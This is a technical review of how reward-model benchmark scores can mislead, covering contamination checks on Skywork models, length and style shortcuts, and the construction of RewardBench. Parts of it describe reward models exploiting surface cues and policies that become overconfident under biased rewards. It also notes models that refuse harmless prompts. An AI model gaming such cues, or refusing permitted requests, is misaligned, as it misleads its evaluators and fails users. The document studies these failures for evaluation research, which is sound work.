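The half-point change on RewardBench is much weaker evidence that cleaning improved the models. Each average comes from one training run, and the retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop, which the description of the original runs doesn't mention. Scores that the team later published for other benchmarks also show that retraining can move a result by more than half a point. On RM-Bench, the cleaned 8B model scored 7.1 points below the original, and its average over seven benchmarks fell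 from 70.1% to 69.1%. The 27B model's average rose from 70.5% to 71.2%.

The case also does not show that contamination is harmless in general. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other deliberately contaminated by training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one, despite having slightly less training data in total.

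### Zhilin Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

The question came up again in July 2025 with the next Skywork models. The flagship 8B model led every other reward model on seven benchmarks. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) thought this was too good to be true, partly because scores on some of these benchmarks barely correlate with one another. The JudgeBench result seemed especially odd, since its problems call for long reasoning and the model scores an answer in a single pass. Skywork had not released the training data, so Wang looked for an indirect way to test whether it contained benchmark data.

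Each of JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK". The question can be answered without this instruction, and the answers state the letter elsewhere. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers, then scored five Skywork models again. A model that judges the content should do about as well as before.

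| Model | Original | Instruction removed | Drop in points | Net items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship (Llama 3.1 8B, extra data) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 9 |
| 2024 model, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | about 8 |
| 2024 model, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 9 |

The flagship lost its whole lead over the ordinary V2 model, which uses the same base model. The flagship was also trained on pairs from a pool of 14 million that the team had initially discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Wang concluded that the flagship had overfitted to this part of JudgeBench, and that contamination was possible but not certain.

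The sample is small. The flagship's score fell by 14 more items than the ordinary V2 model's. For example, the flagship could have got 31 items newly wrong and 10 newly right, and the other model 12 newly wrong and 5 newly right. If the two models' changes are independent, the standard error of the difference would then be about 7 items, so the excess would be about two standard errors. If neither model got any item newly right, the standard error would be about 5 items and the evidence would be stronger. The close agreement among the four other models strengthens the evidence, but Wang chose this test after noticing a suspicious score, which weakens it.

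Since all five models got worse, part of the drop is probably unrelated to contamination. A reward model of this type computes its score at the last token, and Wang's edit removed a conspicuous statement of the final choice from the answers. The flagship may have learned to rely on such statements more than the other models did.

Skywork's filter is another reason for doubt. The team says it removed every training pair that shared a 13-gram with the first prompt of any evaluation item. The deleted instruction is more than 20 words long, so the filter should have caught any pair with the same wording in its first prompt. If the filter worked on all the data, the flagship must have learned the habit from reworded prompts, later turns in a conversation, or answers with similar endings.

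A follow-up could test the flagship on MMLU-Pro questions that are not in JudgeBench, with newly generated answers and the same instruction added. If removing the instruction lowered the flagship's score by 13 points, it would have overfitted to the format. If the score fell by only 5 points, memorization of the JudgeBench items would be the better explanation.

Wang also suspected the base model. He wrote that Llama 3.1 beat Qwen3 by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after training on the same preference data. Those gaps match the scores of the flagship model, which had extra data. The gaps between the two V2 models that did train on the same data are smaller but still large, at 10.2 and 6.6 points. Llama may have memorised source questions, but it could also suit this data better.

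Skywork doesn't seem to have answered Wang's test directly. Liu and colleagues posted the first two versions of their paper on 2 and 3 July 2025, and a later revision describes a stricter check. The check searched prompts and answers together for matching runs of 5 to 13 words, and a language model then reviewed the matches. None of the new matches turned out to be real contamination. This check would find copied answers but miss paraphrases, because the language model reviewed only the n-gram matches.

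The revision also adds RLHF results, which Wang had complained were missing. Policies trained with the ordinary V2 Llama model beat those trained with older Skywork models, but the team didn't report this test for the flagship. In early experiments for *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), another group used the same ordinary model's scores to label training data. This significantly degraded the resulting language models, despite the reward model's high score on RewardBench 2.

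Skywork's flagship beat the best earlier model in the team's comparison by 4.4 points on RewardBench 2, which appeared only in June 2025 and uses mostly unpublished prompts. Contamination with older benchmarks would not explain that lead. The flagship is most likely a strong model whose JudgeBench score is somewhat inflated, but nobody can determine by how much without the training data.

### Rewriting the test items

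Wang's edit is a rewriting test, which changes an item's wording without changing which answer is better. reWordBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, applies many such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy even after small changes, and in some cases fell well below 50%.

Memorisation alone can't explain accuracy below 50%. If a change only prevented recall, the model would do as well as it does on new items, which should be no worse than guessing. A lower score means that the change itself led the model to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues targeted this brittleness by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

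To separate memorisation from the effect of rewriting, an auditor needs to rewrite the benchmark pairs and a second set of pairs that are certainly not in the training data, using the same method for both. If accuracy falls by 9 points on the benchmark and by 6 on the new pairs, only the 3-point difference suggests memorisation. If the model uses added input features, the auditor also has to recompute them from the rewritten text, or they will still describe the original wording.

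### Related generators and judges

Training and test data can be connected even if they share no text. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 study of judges that favour student models related to them, describes three relationships between the model that generates the training data and the model that judges the results. They may be the same model, one may have learned from the other's output, or they may belong to the same family.

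Reward models face the same problem when related language models label both the training pairs and the benchmark. RMB is one of the seven benchmarks in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. GPT-4 rated its answers, and people then checked the data. GPT-4o was one of the models that labelled Skywork's training pairs. Part of a high RMB score could therefore reflect preferences that GPT-4 and GPT-4o share, which an n-gram search would not detect.

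An added input can introduce this problem even if the baseline doesn't have it. Suppose a reward model is trained on human choices and given critiques written by GPT-4o, but GPT-4 labelled the test pairs. The critiques help the model predict GPT-4's opinion. Placebo critiques would not, so the gain would appear to come from real content in the critiques. The gain should shrink on pairs labelled by humans or pairs with answers that a program can check.

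### Rescoring with leaked items marked wrong

A more recent paper, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), proposes correcting the score itself. It tests whether a base language model can recite a benchmark. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it has answered. Some models continue with other questions from the test set. An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

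The researchers then mark every leaked item wrong and keep the total number of items the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Original average, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The language model ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had reproduced from memory 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelled word in one of them.

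The adjusted score is deliberately harsh. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which understates its programming ability because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. The method can also miss leaks, because a model may recognise an item without being able to reproduce it. It produces false matches on one benchmark, WinoGrande, because the sentences come in nearly identical pairs and a model given one can write the other without having trained on it.

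The study doesn't cover reward models. A finished reward model outputs a score, not text, so it can't reproduce test examples. An auditor can instead run the recitation test on its base model and search the preference data separately.

### When contamination cancels out

If the text-only baseline and the model with the added input start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs, they have had the same exposure to the test items. Let $s$ be the share of test pairs that are contaminated. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the accuracies without and with the added input on clean pairs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the accuracies on contaminated pairs. The reported gain is

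$$(1-s)(a_1-a_0)+s(m_1-m_0)$$

When both models recall the contaminated pairs equally well, $m_1=m_0$ and the second term disappears. The absolute scores are too high, but the measured gain is too small. If 30% of the pairs are contaminated and the added input raises accuracy by 6 points on the rest, the reported gain will be 4.2 points.

The effect of memorised test data doesn't cancel out if the two models use different checkpoints, as when a new method uses Llama 3.1 and its baseline Qwen3. It can also fail to cancel with a shared checkpoint, if the added input makes memorised items easier to recall. A critique may restate a fact from a memorised solution and so prompt the reward model to favour the matching answer. If the training data contains an exact copy of a test pair, an input computed from the text, such as reading times, will be the same for both copies and give the model another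 way to recognise the pair. Placebos can't distinguish easier recall from the benefit of legitimate content, just as they can't expose a leaked label. Extra layers or a longer training run may also help the new model memorise more.

The added input can also have the opposite effect. If the base model memorised a prompt and answer as continuous text, a row of feature tokens between them may prevent the new model from using that memorisation. The baseline still benefits from it, so a useful input may appear worthless.

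The remedy is to measure the gain separately on flagged and unflagged pairs. In this invented example, a search flags 70 of 350 test pairs:

| Test pairs | Text only | With added input | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 350 | 224 correct (64.0%) | 242 correct (69.1%) | 5.1 |
| 70 flagged | 56 correct (80.0%) | 67 correct (95.7%) | 15.7 |
| 280 unflagged | 168 correct (60.0%) | 175 correct (62.5%) | 2.5 |
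| All 350, flagged pairs marked wrong | 168 correct (48.0%) | 175 correct (50.0%) | 2.0 |

More than half of the reported gain comes from the flagged fifth of the test set. The unflagged pairs give the better estimate of the gain, 2.5 points. Counting the flagged pairs as errors for both models shrinks even a real gain, because it adds 70 pairs on which neither model can improve. It also lowers the baseline's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes the score hard to interpret.

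The flagged pairs may differ from the others in ways other than contamination. For example, if most of them are mathematics problems and the added input helps most with mathematics, the gain will be larger on the flagged pairs even if contamination has no effect. Comparing flagged and unflagged pairs within each subject reduces this problem, but with 70 flagged pairs, each comparison will include only a few of them.

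## Length, format and other surface cues in preference data

A reward model can pick the chosen answer without judging quality, even on test pairs it has never seen. Chosen answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted than rejected ones, and these surface cues predict the label in both training and test data. If an added input makes a cue easier to use, accuracy rises, and a search for leaked labels or copied test items will not detect the problem.

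### Cues in preference datasets

Length is the best-documented cue. Singhal and colleagues (2023), cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), found that the longer answer is the chosen one in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, so a program that always picks the longer answer would be right that often. Reward models trained on such data exaggerate the imbalance, and their scores become strongly correlated with length. This is expected, because a model with no other information gets the most pairs right by always picking the longer answer, even if longer answers win only 60% of comparisons.

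Many reward models also favour Markdown, lists and emojis. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) studied length and Markdown in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 identified annotators judged 10,461 comparisons. The annotators favoured Markdown and long answers, defined as those with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. A language model trained directly on their choices, without a separate reward model, picked up both preferences.

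The team also measured the effect with a known bias by adding a first name to the end of each answer in another dataset and simulating annotators who favoured some names. The average bias was about 1.0 in log-odds, which means an annotator would choose the answer with the favoured name 73% of the time if two answers were equally good. The language model used favoured names half the time before ordinary training and 96% of the time afterwards.

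Agreement with the user also predicts labels, and in 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that it was among the strongest predictors in the company's helpfulness data. They described pairs of answers with 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71% of the labels, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

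A response's opening phrase can also affect its score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with the hedge, although the hedged version is less misleading.

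A surface feature can come to predict the winner by two routes, which Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe. Let $\Delta\phi_s$ be the difference in surface features between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\Delta\phi_c$ the difference in the features that people actually care about. Reliance on the surface features arises if

$$\mathbb E[\Delta\phi_s]\neq 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb E[\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_c^{\top}]\neq 0$$

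The first inequality holds when annotators simply like long answers. The second holds when, for instance, correct solutions show more steps and so use more words. Both inequalities are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from that source doesn't remove the reliance on length.

### Models that receive only part of the input

Partial-input baselines measure how well a model performs without information that a fair judgment should need. The most useful one for preference data leaves out the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training gives a reward model little reason to use the prompt. Nearly every training pair has two answers that appear in no other pair, so the loss can fall steadily while the model ignores the prompt.

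They tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, by replacing each prompt with other prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values. Some of this stability is reasonable, since a clear answer may be better than a muddled one whatever the question. But if the scores reflected relevance to the prompt, the gaps should have changed far more.

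Mao and colleagues split each score gap $\Delta r$ into a prompt-free part $\Delta r_2$, which depends only on the two answers, and a prompt-related remainder. They define the prompt-free part as the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{x}\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2\big)\right]=\tfrac12$$

The average runs over prompts $x$, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced these two answers. Subtracting $\Delta r_2$ from the gap makes the average preference between the answers even, so any preference that remains depends on the prompt. Suppose only two prompts are plausible, each equally likely, and the gap is 3 under the real one and 1 under the other. Then $\Delta r_2$ is 2, because $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ average one half, and only 1 of the real prompt's gap of 3 depends on the prompt.

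Reward models can rely heavily on the answers and neglect the prompt, as an experiment by Mao and colleagues shows. They took pairs from SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, and added copies with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt ended with an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, whichever made the reversed label correct. A model that used the prompt could therefore learn both versions. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for one trained only on the original pairs. Prioritising pairs with small prompt-free gaps during training raised the average to 51.6%.

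*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* removes the question from the reward model's input. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a small reward model picked one. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 64.4% without selection, 66.5% when the reward model received the question and the solutions, and 66.1% when it received only the solutions, so 1.7 points of the 2.1-point gain remained without the question. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than deleting the question did, so the model uses the question when it has one, apparently to check that the solution matches.

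A mathematics solution often restates the question, and an arithmetic slip is visible even without the question, so high partial-input accuracy is not a fault in itself. A model trained without the question might score even higher.

Other baselines use truncated answers. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained two-billion-parameter reward models on the beginnings of answers from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The models' accuracies are averages over four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness.

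| Share of each answer kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 87.0% |
| 30% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 70.5% |

The first tenth of each answer is enough to predict 70.5% of the labels. An opening can contain real content, such as a wrong result in the first sentence. It can also reveal length, because a tenth of a 400-word answer is 40 words, while a tenth of a 200-word answer is 20. An auditor who wants to isolate opening phrases should keep the same number of words from every answer, such as the first 15.

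Measuring the gain with and without the prompt also helps explain it. Suppose an added input raises accuracy from 66% to 70% when the model has the prompt, and from 62% to 67% when it doesn't. Most of the benefit then doesn't depend on the prompt, so surface cues are a likely explanation.

### How an added input can carry a cue

Summed reading times, for example, mostly measure length. If a program predicts about 210 milliseconds per word, a 100-word answer gets a total of about 21 seconds and a 250-word answer gets about 52.5. A reward model given this total no longer has to work out the answer's length from the text.

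Averaging the feature per word removes most of the effect of length but can introduce other cues. Technical vocabulary raises the average, and lists or table markup may change it in ways unrelated to reading.

Other added inputs also reflect length and format. Scrolling distance grows with the length of the page. A long answer gives a critic more to discuss, and a critic that praises "clear structure" may be responding to headings. A rubric with ten separate requirements favours answers that mention ten things. A user profile that records a taste for detail may help only by leading the reward model to pick the longer answer. That is legitimate for that user, but it is a much smaller discovery than a model of the user's values.

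A gain over a random-noise placebo may still be a length effect, because the noise contains no word count.

### Length-only models and surface regressions

The simplest check is a program that always picks the longer answer. If it scores 60% on the test set, a reward model could reach about 60% using length alone. The auditor should also try a small model that predicts the preferred answer from the two lengths, since longer answers may win only up to a point. An answer twice as long as the other may tend to win, while one five times as long tends to lose.

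A regression can include several cues at once. Let $\phi(A)$ list the surface features of answer A, such as the logarithm of its word count, the numbers of headings, list items and emojis, and whether it opens with a hedge or agrees with the user. Then fit

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\sigma\left(w^{\top}[\phi(A)-\phi(B)]\right)$$

on the training pairs and measure its accuracy on the test pairs. The formula has no constant term because which answer is called A should be random. If the order on the annotator's screen might have mattered, the auditor can add it as another feature.

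This regression measures how predictive the cues are, but the auditor also needs to know whether the added input made the reward model use them more. To find out, the auditor can divide each model's score gaps by their standard deviation, subtract the baseline's gap from the augmented model's for every test pair, and regress this change on the difference in surface features between the two responses. If length alone explains 60% of the variation in the change, the input has mainly altered how the model treats length.

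### Accuracy within groups

In a hypothetical test set of 400 pairs, annotators chose the longer answer in 240 and the shorter one in the other 160.

| Test pairs | Text-only baseline | With added input |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen (240) | 150 correct (62.5%) | 204 correct (85.0%) |
| Shorter answer chosen (160) | 100 correct (62.5%) | 72 correct (45.0%) |
| All 400 | 250 correct (62.5%) | 276 correct (69.0%) |
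| Average of the two groups | 62.5% | 65.0% |

The reported gain is 6.5 points, but the average accuracy over the two groups rises by only 2.5. That average estimates accuracy on data where longer and shorter answers win equally often. The augmented model picked the longer answer in 292 pairs, compared with 210 for the baseline (150 correctly and 60 wrongly).

A strong preference for long answers can hide an improvement in judgment by causing errors in the second group, so attributing 4 points to length and only 2.5 to a real gain may understate the improvement. A fairer comparison also gives the baseline a length bonus. If the baseline's score gaps follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a constant bonus large enough to bring its accuracy to 85% in the first group would lower it to about 34% in the second, for roughly 259 correct answers in all. The augmented model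 gets 276. On this assumption, a plain length bonus could account for about 9 of the 26 additional correct answers, and the other 17 need another explanation. An auditor who has the actual scores can skip the assumption and tune the bonus on validation data.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet report a case in which overall accuracy hides a large change. They reweighted the training pairs of a nine-billion-parameter reward model to make it rely less on style, then tested it on RM-Bench.

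| Model | Chosen answer has the more elaborate style | Same style | Rejected answer has the more elaborate style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The difference between the outer groups shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy barely moved. The team computed the weights from losses on RM-Bench and deliberately sought worse results in the first group, so the table doesn't show how well the method works on new data. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. An audit therefore can't treat unchanged overall accuracy as evidence that a model still handles style the same way.

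With enough pairs, an auditor can use finer groups, such as ten bands of the ratio between the two responses' lengths. A band with 20 pairs gives only a rough estimate of the gain, but if the gain appears only in the bands with very unequal lengths, it probably comes from a length cue.

### Matched pairs, residuals and controlled edits

Matching keeps only the test pairs in which the two answers are alike on the suspected cues, for instance pairs whose answers differ in length by at most 5% and contain no Markdown. Length can't contribute much to a gain on these pairs. However, a test set of 400 pairs may have only 50 that match, and those may be unusual in other ways.

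Residualising keeps all the pairs and subtracts the part of the added input that the cue explains. Suppose a regression on the training answers predicts a total reading time of 400 milliseconds plus 210 milliseconds per word. The prediction for a 100-word answer is then 21,400 milliseconds. If the answer's feature value is 23,400, the auditor replaces it with the residual, 2,000, and retrains the model. Any gain that remains doesn't depend on a linear relationship between reading time and word count, though it may still depend on a curved one.

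One can also residualise the reward model's scores by replacing $r$ with $r-g\phi$, where $\phi$ is the cue and $g$ is the model's estimated reliance on it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, by construction, the corrected score has no linear reliance on the cue in the data used to estimate $g$. Testing the correction on that data therefore can't show whether it works on new answers.

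Controlled edits come closest to an experiment because they change the cue and hold the substance fixed. Fein and colleagues had a language model solve grade-school mathematics problems, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. If a reward model scores solutions by their correctness, the original and lengthened versions should outscore the incorrect solution equally often.

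Moya and colleagues use pairs of this kind, equal in substance but different on the surface, which they call ties. The score gap $m_i$ on a tie should be zero. Over $N$ ties, a reward model's reliance on the surface feature is

$$E=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i^2$$

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. An auditor can compute $E$ for the baseline and the augmented model, again after putting their scores on the same scale. If the added input triples $E$ for length, it has made the model more sensitive to length. As with rewritten benchmark items, the auditor has to recompute the added input. Someone should also read a sample of the edits, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may add an error or a useful explanation.

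### Planted artifacts in CreativePreferences

All of these checks depend on the auditor thinking of the right cue. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues published a broader search in their work on CreativePreferences, a collection of 2.8 million texts with human preference labels in seven fields, from jokes to patents. They used programs to propose many features that predict the labels, then tested each feature for signs that it was spurious.

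Some tests check whether a model can predict the label without reading the text properly. If it still predicts the label after the words are scrambled, it may be using isolated words or a source marker. Other tests hold a known cue fixed and check whether the suspected feature still predicts the label. For example, first-person stories might get more upvotes only because horror prompts attract both first-person writing and votes, in which case the effect would disappear among horror stories. Finally, a language model judges whether each feature concerns the quality of the work or only how the work was selected or collected.

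To test the search, the team planted artifacts in the joke data. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the well-received jokes and 15% of the others. In a second test, they resampled the jokes so that era predicted the label. The search detected the artifacts every time.

The footnote mark was a strong cue. Given one joke from each group, a program that picks the one with the mark, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 70% of the time:

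$$0.55\times0.85+\tfrac12\,(0.55\times0.15+0.45\times0.85)=0.70$$

Perfect detection at that strength doesn't show that the search would catch a cue that identifies the chosen answer only 52 or 53% of the time, which could still account for a gain of a few points. An auditor using this method should plant cues of several strengths. With predicted reading times, one could raise all the values by 5% in 55% of chosen answers and 15% of rejected ones, then repeat the test with 35% and 25%, which makes a cue that identifies the chosen answer only 55% of the time. If the checks miss the weaker cue, finding nothing in the original data rules out only strong cues.

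The team treated spurious features differently depending on their type. They split the data by features present in more than 60% of it, deleted text that a program could easily find, such as signatures and automated notices, and residualised the scores on the remaining features. They acknowledge that these steps change what the model predicts. After controlling for length, it predicts which text people prefer given its length, rather than which text they prefer overall.

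### When length reflects quality

People often have good reasons to choose the longer answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* treats length as a bias, but attributes it to people's usual preference for more detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words. If an added input helps a reward model recognise thoroughness, controlling for length will remove part of a real gain.

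The preference labels can't settle how much of the effect is legitimate. Ferrara and colleagues prove this with a model in which annotator $k$ perceives an answer's quality as $r+\theta_k\delta$. Here $r$ is its real quality, $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has the attribute (such as being long) and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias. For any number $c$,

$$r+\theta_k\delta=(r+c\,\delta)+(\theta_k-c)\,\delta$$

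Raising the real value of length by $c$ and lowering every annotator's bias toward it by $c$ leaves the predicted votes unchanged. If length is worthless and every annotator has a bias of 1, annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. They do the same if length is worth 1 and nobody is biased. The votes can therefore show that one annotator likes length more than another, but not whether they all like it too much.

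An auditor needs evidence from outside the labels to decide between these readings. For questions with checkable answers, the auditor can test whether longer answers are more often correct. To separate padding from substance in open-ended answers, the auditor can lengthen an answer in two ways by the same number of words, once by repeating what it already contains and once by adding a relevant fact. A gain that comes from favouring the version with the added fact is worth having. Until these tests are done, the raw gain and the gain within length groups should appear side by side, since neither is the right number on its own.

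### Overcorrection and bias substitution

Treating every length effect as a defect has already caused problems. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, a reward model from 2023 picked correct solutions of normal length no more often than chance, but often picked them once they were lengthened. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias. They were less likely to pick a correct solution after it was lengthened, and sometimes picked a concise wrong one instead.

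Fein and colleagues reduced length bias, whether it favored long or short answers, by removing a single direction from the model's internal state, the one that separates long from short versions of the same solution. The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging. It didn't work well on the biases toward agreeing with the user or toward the style of particular language models, which seem to be entangled with other features.

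Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, so that the reward became

$$r-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used values of 0, 4 and 8 for the length penalty's weight, $\lambda$, with four random seeds each. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the language model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. One possible reason is that qualifications take up words and are easy to cut.

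Ferrara and colleagues found a related problem in their data with planted names. Each name signalled both a gender and an ethnicity, and the simulated annotators were biased on both. Correcting for only one bias left the other in the trained model and only partly removed the targeted one.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that accuracy on a fixed test set can be identical whether a correction removes a bias, shifts it to another feature or overcorrects it, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The three outcomes differ only on the answers that a language model produces once it is optimising the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to show which outcome had occurred.

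Methods that don't require a list of cues may help. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's internal state into two parts and compute the score from only one. They train the other part to retain information about the answer while making it useless for predicting preferences. In their tests, the score was less sensitive to both length and agreement with the user, but they already knew to look for those two cues.

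An added input can shift a reward model's reliance from one surface cue to another, just as a deliberate correction can. If mouse movements make the model depend less on length, it may depend more on confident wording, and its accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same. An auditor who finds a smaller length effect should therefore repeat the controlled edits for hedging, formatting and agreement with the user, using answers that the augmented model ranks first among many candidates.

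## How reward benchmarks are built and what scores well on them

Benchmarks contain surface cues too, often because of how their developers obtained the wrong answers. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, wrong one at −0.92. The model ranked the pair correctly, but it may have preferred the first answer because it was correct, because it was shorter, or both. If the correct answer is also the shorter one in hundreds of a benchmark's pairs, an added input can raise accuracy just by making the model more sensitive to length.

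### Who wrote the answers in RewardBench

RewardBench has 23 subsets. In many of them, the chosen and rejected answers come from different writers. The table covers all but one, a set of 100 ordinary instruction-following pairs.

| Subset | Pairs | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
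| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003, an older OpenAI model |
| MT Bench (three subsets) | 105 | Answers with high ratings from GPT-4 | Answers with lower ratings |
| LLMBar adversarial (four subsets) | 319 | Answers that follow the instruction | Mostly answers to a similar but different instruction |
| Refusals (two subsets) | 200 | Refusals by GPT-3.5 | Harmful answers by an uncensored model |
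| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless replies | Harmful answers |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusals | Compliant answers |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Helpful answers | Refusals, some of them the same fixed sentence |
| PRM Math | 447 | Reference solutions | Wrong solutions by a version of GPT-4 |
| HumanEvalPack (six languages) | 984 | Working code | Code with a bug |

A score far below 50% is a clear sign of a shortcut. In Lambert and colleagues' results, three public reward models scored 4.3%, 8.7% and 10.7% on PRM Math. A model that gets 4.3% distinguishes the two answers in each pair almost perfectly but scores the wrong one higher, so reversing its scores would yield about 96%. It is probably responding to the difference in style between reference solutions and a language model's answers. An added input that made such a model score machine-written solutions lower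 could produce a huge gain on PRM Math without making the model any better at judging mathematics.

The two responses in a code pair often differ by only one or two tokens. The model that scored 4.3% on PRM Math got 0.6% of the code pairs right in one programming language and 100% in another. The problems are the same in both languages, so skill at finding bugs can't explain the difference.

In the adversarial LLMBar pairs, unlike in most preference data, the rejected answer looks good but answers the wrong question, so models that reward polish do badly. One scored 17.4% on one of these subsets. An added input could raise accuracy on these pairs by making the model score polished writing lower, even if the model still makes little use of the instruction.

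A model that always preferred the refusal or harmless reply would get 490 of the 740 safety pairs right, or 66%. The 250 XSTest pairs with a harmless prompt test for this habit. UltraRM-13B, a reward model with the opposite habit, got 94.8% of those pairs right but only 18% of the pairs that test refusal of dangerous requests. Safety accuracy can therefore change because a model favours refusals more or less than before, even if it is no better at recognising danger.

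### Length in RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues tried to keep the chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. For AlpacaEval Length, they picked two models of different quality whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters. More than ten reward models scored above 90% on it, so they must have used something other than average length.

Lambert and colleagues compared the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers in each subset, and acknowledged that more detailed tests are needed. Equal averages do not rule out a length cue. If the chosen answer is 100 characters longer in 70 of the 95 pairs and 219 characters shorter in the other 25, the averages differ by only 16 characters, but a program that always picks the longer answer scores 74%. An auditor should run that program on every subset, along with one that always picks the shorter answer.

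### How subset gains become a headline score

RewardBench's headline score is an average of section scores. In the Reasoning section, mathematics and code each count for half. The original leaderboard also included a fifth section, Prior Sets, which consists of older preference test sets and has half the weight of the others:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\text{Chat}+\text{Chat Hard}+\text{Safety}+\text{Reasoning}+\tfrac12\,\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

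Some later papers, such as *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), average only the first four sections, leaving out Prior Sets. This can reverse a ranking. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B beats StableLM 2 12B Chat by 79.3 to 77.4 with Prior Sets but loses by 79.8 to 81.0 without them. Leaving them out also raises ArmoRM's score from 89.0 to 90.8, so comparing papers that use different formulas can show a false gain of almost two points.

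Section weights also make some pairs count far more than others. A macro average is an average over sections, and a micro average is an average over all pairs.

| Part | Pairs | Points per pair, four-section average | Points per pair, all pairs equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Safety | 740 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Mathematics | 447 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
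| Code | 984 | 0.013 | 0.034 |

Getting one more chat pair right raises the official score as much as getting five or six more code pairs right. Both the official score and the unweighted average over all pairs are valid, but an auditor should calculate both and use the same one for the baseline and the new model.

### RM-Bench and PPE

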